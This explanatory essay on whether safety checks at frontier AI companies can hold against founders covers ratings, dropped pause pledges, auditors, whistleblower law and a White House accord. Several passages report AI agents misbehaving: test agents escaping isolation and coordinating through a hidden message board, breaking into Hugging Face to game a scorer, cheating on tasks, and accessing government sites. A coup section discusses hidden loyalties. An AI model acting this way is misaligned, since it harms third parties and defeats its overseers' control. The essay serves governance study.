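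The two ratings can differ sharply. SaferAI gave xAI 75% for its written commitments to protect staff who report problems, while the Future of Life Institute gave the company an F for governance and said there was no evidence of a meaningful safety team. A promise to protect safety staff has little effect if a company employs very few of them.

Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, but the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. These four companies have very different owners and structures. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) adds that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have set up a lasting alternative.

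### Cheating by AI models

The security startup Gray Swan began publishing test results for individual AI models in December 2026. One benchmark in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often an AI agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

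These figures are weak evidence about governance because they measure models rather than organizations. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8% under the same controlling founders, chief executive and review councils. Differences between the models, such as size and training, must explain most of that range.

OpenAI and Anthropic models did take the seven best places, which suggests that some companies train more consistently against cheating. Both companies have founders as chief executives, but so does xAI. OpenAI achieved the lowest cheating rate only four months after its agents attacked another company, so a good score for a finished model is weak evidence of how safely its developer tests unfinished ones.

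### OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They got around both restrictions through Artifactory, an internal service for installing software packages, and then broke into Hugging Face.

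Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would check their method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

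The investigators studied the agents' behavior, but OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were outside their scope. OpenAI also chose the dates they could examine and could redact nonpublic information. Outsiders therefore depend mostly on OpenAI to learn which internal controls failed.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the technical barriers failed because agents found and combined unknown flaws in Artifactory. OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on the ExploitGym tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

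People missed the danger too. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed that agents had reached the internet without permission. On July 5, after agents had overloaded Artifactory and caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident. The leaders handling it did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. The security team fixed the flaws it knew about and rebuilt Artifactory, which happened to erase the board. The tests then resumed, and by July 8 the agents had built a new board.

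*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) says that OpenAI did not learn about the break-in until a week after it happened. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On July 20, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that Sam Altman or another executive overruled someone who wanted to stop the tests. The failure looks more like NASA's than OceanGate's, because some employees had seen a warning sign and the people deciding whether to continue did not understand it. OpenAI made this bureaucratic kind of mistake even with a prominent founder in charge.

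OpenAI has since set clearer rules for when to escalate a concern and who can stop a test or approve its restart. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to prove that launching Challenger was unsafe. OpenAI also paused some of its training, and in late August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) was still on hold.

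The attack does not show that OpenAI had weaker controls than its rivals. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) says that Anthropic's agents had also reached the internet from supposedly secure environments and hacked into companies. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

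### Anthropic's dropped pledge and its delay

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. In February 2026 a new version dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

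An earlier version had a similar exception. Under it, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor had built an equally dangerous model without equivalent protection, because it reasoned that its own contribution to the risk "would be small". This may be true of any one company, but every leading developer can make the same argument about the others. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could lead the whole industry to lower its standards.

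Anthropic's earlier policy required its board to approve changes and the company to consult its Long-Term Benefit Trust, but these requirements did not preserve the pledge. People with the power to change a company's rules can remove a safety check through proper procedure, without dismissing anyone or ignoring a warning.

Critics cited Anthropic's weakened pledges when it sold shares to the public that November. On November 18, the day before the offering, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing "to build it first", and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

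The signatories included the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. People who disagree so widely about AI are unlikely to share one motive. But some, including Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, had ties to competitors. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, also signed. The institute had ranked Anthropic first but given it only a C+, so the ranking is compatible with his signature.

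On November 30 Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would postpone the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company would also withhold new frontier models from general release until it had better filters against misuse.

This is some of the best evidence in favor of founder control. Anthropic had raised more than $81 billion eleven days earlier from investors who had almost no votes with which to punish a delay. Amodei also acted without waiting for rivals. The Future of Life Institute had complained in July that AI companies supported a pause only if their competitors paused too.

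But no published rule required the delay, and Anthropic's leaders can end it at their discretion. Under the old policy, an employee or regulator could have asked whether a model had reached a set threshold and whether the required safeguards were ready. Now they have to ask whether Amodei still thinks a delay is justified. Anthropic has moved some of its authority to stop from a rule back to its leaders, whereas Rickover did the opposite with his manuals and examining boards.

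### Episodes at xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's test results. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI had promised in its framework to share such results. A draft of the framework had also set specific limits for dangerous capabilities, which Grok 4 exceeded in tests of hacking ability. xAI removed those limits from the final framework, which it published that August. It may have had a good technical reason, but limits cannot restrain a company that removes them after its model exceeds them.

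Google, which has far more formal review, was also late with its documentation. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March 2025 and published the model card several weeks later. Internal councils may have examined the model properly before the launch, but outsiders could not check. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute still could not tell which body at Google DeepMind can halt a release without senior executives' agreement.

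The clearest example at Meta is its treatment of dissent. The institute considered Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but said the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing criticism in other ways. In March 2025, for example, Meta persuaded an arbitrator to order Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former executive, to stop promoting a memoir that criticized the company. Her book was mostly about social media and politics, but an AI researcher who saw the case would have learned that Meta might take legal action against former employees who criticize it.

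None of these episodes involved a safety officer publicly ordering a halt and a founder refusing. Such confrontations may be rare, or companies may keep them private. The record contains more broken promises to publish documents than failed attempts to stop a model, because outsiders can easily see when a document is missing.

### Market pressure as a rival explanation

Who runs an AI company may matter less than the company's need for money. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have different legal structures but all say they want to benefit humanity. Lévesque concludes that all three still "move to the beat of the market" and resolve conflicts in favor of their financial interests.

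Training and running frontier models costs so much that developers constantly need new capital, and investors expect a return. Lévesque notes that Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026 despite $33.2 billion in revenue.

This argument explains the retreat from pause commitments better than founder control does. Four companies with different structures weakened the same kind of promise, and some said their decision depended on what competitors did. It also explains why voting control gives founders less freedom than it seems to. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk are better protected from their shareholders than almost any other chief executives, yet Meta and xAI do not have the strongest safety governance. Shareholders' votes are only one source of pressure, and founders may want to win the race for their own reasons.

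But market pressure can't explain why SaferAI scored Anthropic at 49% for governance and Google DeepMind at 12%, because both compete for the same customers. It also doesn't easily explain a six-week delay at Anthropic or the paused training at OpenAI. Either company might have calculated that a serious accident would cost more than lost time. If so, caution is sometimes profitable, and the claim that companies always put money first becomes very hard to test.

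### What the comparison supports

The evidence does not support a general rule that having a founder as chief executive weakens an AI company's safety checks. It better supports a narrower worry about founders' voting control, but that evidence comes from three companies. One is Google, whose controlling founders no longer hold executive posts, so it is unclear how their votes would have affected its safety framework.

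None of the ratings measure charisma, so the connection between founders' votes and weak governance could be real even if charisma has nothing to do with it.

SaferAI could learn more by scoring Anthropic again now that its founders hold a majority of the votes. If Anthropic's governance score fell while those of OpenAI and Microsoft held steady, founder control would look more like a cause of weaker checks. Records of disputes between safety staff and executives would be better evidence, and outside auditors might eventually collect some. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire such auditors.

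## Which arrangements could make a safety check hold against a founder?

A safety check can hold against a founder only if the founder cannot replace the people who run it or quietly rewrite their rules. Auditors, separate authority over safety requirements, legal protection for employees and fixed terms of office could all help. But a determined founder could defeat any one of them, usually by controlling the board it relies on, and a passive bureaucracy could keep them all in place without stopping anything dangerous. In September 2026 leading American AI companies agreed to hire outside auditors, whose reports will go to the companies' own boards. Using AI in place of employees could weaken every check, because a leader would need to persuade fewer people.

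### Internal auditors who report to the board

An internal audit department examines whether a company's controls work, and reports to the board instead of to the managers it examines. Listed companies and banks routinely have one. Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, proposed that AI companies have one too in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024). He argued that it would give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and give worried employees a place to report their concerns.

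*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes what the auditors could check: a model's behavior, the systems around it (such as monitoring and access to unreleased models), or the company's governance. Audits of models need scarce specialists and go out of date quickly, because people keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards. Governance audits cost less, and their findings last longer. These audits are also the most useful against a founder, because they cover who approves a release, how staff raise concerns and who can override a safeguard. An auditor could take ten old warnings and trace each one from the engineer who wrote it to the person who decided what to do.

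Gomez and colleagues note that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so about three would appear between annual audits. They recommend checking fast-changing subjects more often, though this takes more of the developers' time.

The American telephone company WorldCom shows how reporting to the board can help. In 2002 its internal auditors, led by Cynthia Cooper, found that managers had disguised billions of dollars of costs. The finance chief, Scott Sullivan, asked her to postpone the audit. She answered to him in daily matters but could also go to the board's audit committee, and she took the evidence to its chair. WorldCom fired Sullivan. But Bernie Ebbers, the chief executive who had built the company, had resigned two months earlier, so the case does not show whether the directors would have supported her against him.

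Schuett himself warned that auditors would struggle to stay independent in fast-moving companies led by founders. At Meta, they would report to directors whom Mark Zuckerberg can replace. Auditors from an outside firm would depend less on the company for their careers, but the same board could end the firm's contract.

A passive company could defeat internal audit more easily, by having auditors confirm that a safety committee met and kept minutes but not check whether it ever changed a decision. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI could allow this. Companies that sign it must make someone responsible for assessing their risk management and must report the results to the board, but they choose who carries out the assessment.

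### A separate owner for the safety rules

Auditors can only report a problem, but an independent technical authority, like the one the Columbia investigators recommended to NASA, can stop a release. At an AI company, this might be a chief safety engineer who controls the list of tests a model has to pass. The people building the model could choose how to pass the tests, but only this engineer could waive one. The engineer's budget would come from the board, so that people seeking a waiver could not cut it.

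A founder who cannot get a waiver might change the rule instead. Anthropic followed its own procedures when it weakened its pledge to pause, and xAI removed its limits on dangerous capabilities after a model had exceeded them. A company could make this harder by applying any weaker rule only to models whose training begins after the change. Its leaders would then have to give up a protection before they knew which product it would delay.

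California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, helps a little. It requires the largest developers to publish and justify any major change to their safety frameworks within 30 days. This exposes changes to criticism but does not prevent them.

The owner of the requirements could also grant waivers too readily. A separate owner would have no schedule to meet, unlike Lawrence Mulloy, who kept waiving the launch constraint on the shuttle's boosters. But anyone who has safely granted ten waivers will find the eleventh easier to grant. AI makes the job harder because nobody knows as much about which tests matter for a new model as the Navy knows about pipes. Some requirements will be wrong, and their owner will have to waive them while remaining willing to refuse other waivers.

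### Auditors from outside

Most outside tests of AI cover individual models, so they cannot show that a company ignored a warning or ran a dangerous experiment internally. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors examine the whole organization. They would study the models, interview staff and read governance records, and compare the company's conduct with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. An auditor with this access at OceanGate could have found that employees did not know how to calculate the score that was supposed to cancel a dive.

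Outsiders have already found intrusions that an AI company missed. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that its agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that the company had not noticed the intrusions and that researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, discovered them.

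A founder's best defense against such auditors is to control what they see. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, and only at the highest could they rule out serious deception. The paper recommends the first level for frontier developers in general and the second, soon, for those with the most advanced models. The upper two are not yet feasible, so for now a founder willing to lie to auditors has a good chance of deceiving them.

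Companies could also pick a lenient auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms in India* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors tended to report readings just under the legal limit when the true readings were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their work. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

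AI auditing would be harder to reform this way, because a second inspector can re-measure a chimney's emissions but may reasonably disagree with the first about whether a safety team is free to object. Still, the experiment supports several of the safeguards in *Frontier AI Auditing*, including new ways of paying auditors, rules against shopping for a favorable auditor, and a body that supervises auditors. Some of the paper's authors work for organizations that test or insure AI systems and would gain from greater demand for audits. The paper also acknowledges that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise" and proposes that findings expire when the facts behind them change.

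### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, executives of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose SpaceX owns xAI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

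Each company agreed to set up "robust internal controls", hire an "independent external auditor" to assess whether they work, and form a board committee to evaluate internal and external auditors' reports. Görgen adds a fourth step, a team to prevent unintended intrusions into other computers. The accord is voluntary, although according to its text "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time. Trump called it "morally binding". The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that the accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it.

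The accord's defenders think flexible commitments suit a technology that changes this fast. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that companies need room to innovate in safety as well as in capabilities. Zuckerberg said the public needs to be confident that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the accord only "a start" (both quoted in Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

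The accord may also make it easier for AI companies to cooperate on safety. They had complained that the main obstacle was antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Austin (2026) points out in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that the accord approves regular meetings where the companies can set safety standards.

Critics object mainly to how much control the companies have over their own supervision. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, complains that the companies can still define the scope of their own oversight. Görgen emphasizes that no public authority receives the auditors' reports or can impose a penalty. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would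 reduce the danger.

Because the reports go to the board, their effect depends on who appoints it. At Anthropic, a damning audit would reach some directors whom the founders cannot dismiss. At Meta and SpaceX, it would reach directors whom Zuckerberg or Musk can replace, so the accord gives those boards more information but little additional power to act on it.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also creating a joint body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. They modeled it on the private organization that polices American stockbrokers. Austin objects that that organization works only because the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it, and that no comparable regulator oversees the new body.

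The government still has its own power, but it may not always use it for safety. Shortly before the accord, Trump had threatened to use criminal and regulatory power against AI companies that tried to slow development. Austin thinks officials could tolerate cooperation they like but bring antitrust cases against a joint slowdown. In October, after Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, a White House task force declared that reporting such incidents and repairing the harm was "not optional" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*).

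### Legal protection for employees who report dangers

Auditors learn much of what they know from staff, who may keep quiet if they could be fired for talking. California's SB 53 bars developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees who report a serious danger to public safety or a violation of the law. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal agency, or someone at the company with authority to investigate. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous channel, update the employee each month on what they have done about the report, and inform their directors every quarter.

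The law also makes it harder to disguise a punishment. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove with strong evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. OceanGate could plausibly have argued that it fired Tony Nissen over a cracked hull rather than for refusing to approve an expedition, but under such a rule it would have had to prove that.

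But SB 53's special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who comes across a danger may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct, and much dangerous work with AI is legal.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Legislators removed special whistleblower protections from the bill before passing it, so employees depend on the state's general labor law, which covers reports of a substantial danger to public health or safety. The 72-hour rule can also help them, because an employee who knows of an unreported incident can point to a broken law without proving how dangerous the model was.

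The European Union's whistleblower directive protects a wider group, including contractors and former employees, and has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026. The people it protects can report directly to the authorities and, in some circumstances, to the public. The directive applies only to reports of breaches of EU law, so an employee whose concern involves no such breach may still be unprotected.

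None of these laws makes a leader act on a warning. According to a New York Times report that Görgen summarizes, OpenAI employees told management months before the attack on Hugging Face that the company was not adequately monitoring its new models during tests. Management answered that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. If the report is right, the attack did not result only from a failure to understand warning signs, and protecting the employees would not have prevented it. Agencies can be just as unresponsive, as David Lochridge found after OceanGate fired him.

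### Fixed terms and succession rules

A fixed term is supposed to let a safety officer say no without fear of dismissal, but its strength depends on who can end it early. Congress limited FBI directors to a single ten-year term in 1976, after J. Edgar Hoover had led the bureau for 48 years. The limit has prevented another tenure that long, but it did not protect William Sessions in 1993 or James Comey in 2017, because a president can dismiss the director at will. Executive Order 12344 gives the director of Naval Reactors stronger protection, since the secretaries of the Navy and Energy must both agree to shorten the director's term.

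An AI company could copy this by requiring both its chief executive and an outside body, such as Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's nonprofit committee, to approve the removal of its head of safety. This would also protect an officer who never objects to anything. A long, nonrenewable term would at least remove the temptation to please whoever would decide on reappointment.

Succession rules can limit the founder's own power. Some companies give founders shares whose extra votes expire on a set date. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large American pension funds, recommends a limit of seven years. Founders may accept such a rule more readily than an immediate loss of control, because they keep their extra votes until the date arrives. The rule therefore offers no protection against a dangerous model built before then, and a founder who still has a majority of the votes could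 postpone the date unless the charter gives other shareholders a veto.

A company also needs to decide in advance who would take over in an emergency, which OpenAI's directors failed to do in 2023. If the board names a deputy early and gives senior staff time to get used to the choice, dismissing the founder is less likely to destroy the company. Founders can sabotage this, as Hyman Rickover did by getting rid of each potential successor, so the board would have to notice when promising deputies kept leaving.

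### What happens when AI does the work

Weber assumed that a ruler needs a staff. Even a leader with total formal power depends on people to carry out orders, and they can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organization Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this check.

Davidson and colleagues worry mainly about someone seizing a country. A coup now needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and it fails if enough of them refuse. If AI systems could do that work, a small group might no longer need anyone's cooperation. They describe three routes. Leaders could openly build AI workers that are loyal to them personally. Someone could train a hidden loyalty into AI systems that other people use, and those systems might pass it on to the next generation they help build. Or a few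 people could keep the best models for themselves and use them for strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

The same reasoning applies on a smaller scale to a safety check inside a company. Suppose a founder wants to skip a safety test, and each employee involved has a 2% chance of refusing and reporting it. If the plan needs 100 employees, the chance that nobody reports it is about 13% (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). If AI does most of the work and the plan needs only five, the chance rises to about 90%. Employees would not really decide independently, but replacing any of them with AI still leaves fewer people who might object.

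Davidson and colleagues propose that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, and that independent teams test models for hidden loyalties. They also want security strong enough that nobody, including senior executives, can obtain a model without these limits. They recommend that developers share advanced capabilities with several parties that can watch one another, and disclose how they use their computing power. A company could apply the same principle to its safety checks by letting AI workers report to the board and requiring several people to approve any change to what those workers will refuse.

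Leaders may not get the obedience this argument assumes. No executive ordered the OpenAI agents to attack Hugging Face. The agents did it while pursuing high scores on a test. Training AI workers to refuse bad orders also means letting them judge which orders are bad, and a system that misjudges could resist legitimate correction. But neither problem restores the check that human staff provide. An AI workforce that usually obeys could still be enough for a founder who wants to avoid a few stubborn engineers.

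Human staff also do not always restrain a leader. OpenAI's employees used their power to restore Sam Altman in 2023. If AI had been doing most of the work, the directors might have been able to dismiss him and carry on. AI workers could make charisma less valuable and legal control more valuable, since whoever has the right to instruct the machines would not need to inspire anyone.

### The costs of stronger checks

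Every additional signature takes time, and delay can be dangerous. After the loss of the Thresher, the Navy had to speed up a reactor restart procedure because its slow precautions could endanger a submarine's crew. An AI company might need to fix a flaw within hours while hackers are exploiting it. The company could let a single person stop the work immediately but require several people to approve a restart. This protects against haste, though a false alarm would still set the company back.

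Formal checks can also crowd out judgment. Staff who must satisfy an internal auditor, an outside auditor and a regulator may spend their time on paperwork and learn to treat anything they aren't asked about as someone else's concern. This would affect small companies most, because a team of thirty cannot staff several independent offices.

The hardest harm to measure is the loss of a founder who would have spent money on safety when investors would not. Amodei could postpone Anthropic's next model partly because outside shareholders had almost no votes. A reform that gave them those votes for accountability might replace a cautious founder with a board that wanted the revenue. A check that can block a release but cannot order one avoids most of this danger, because founders can still be more careful than anyone requires.
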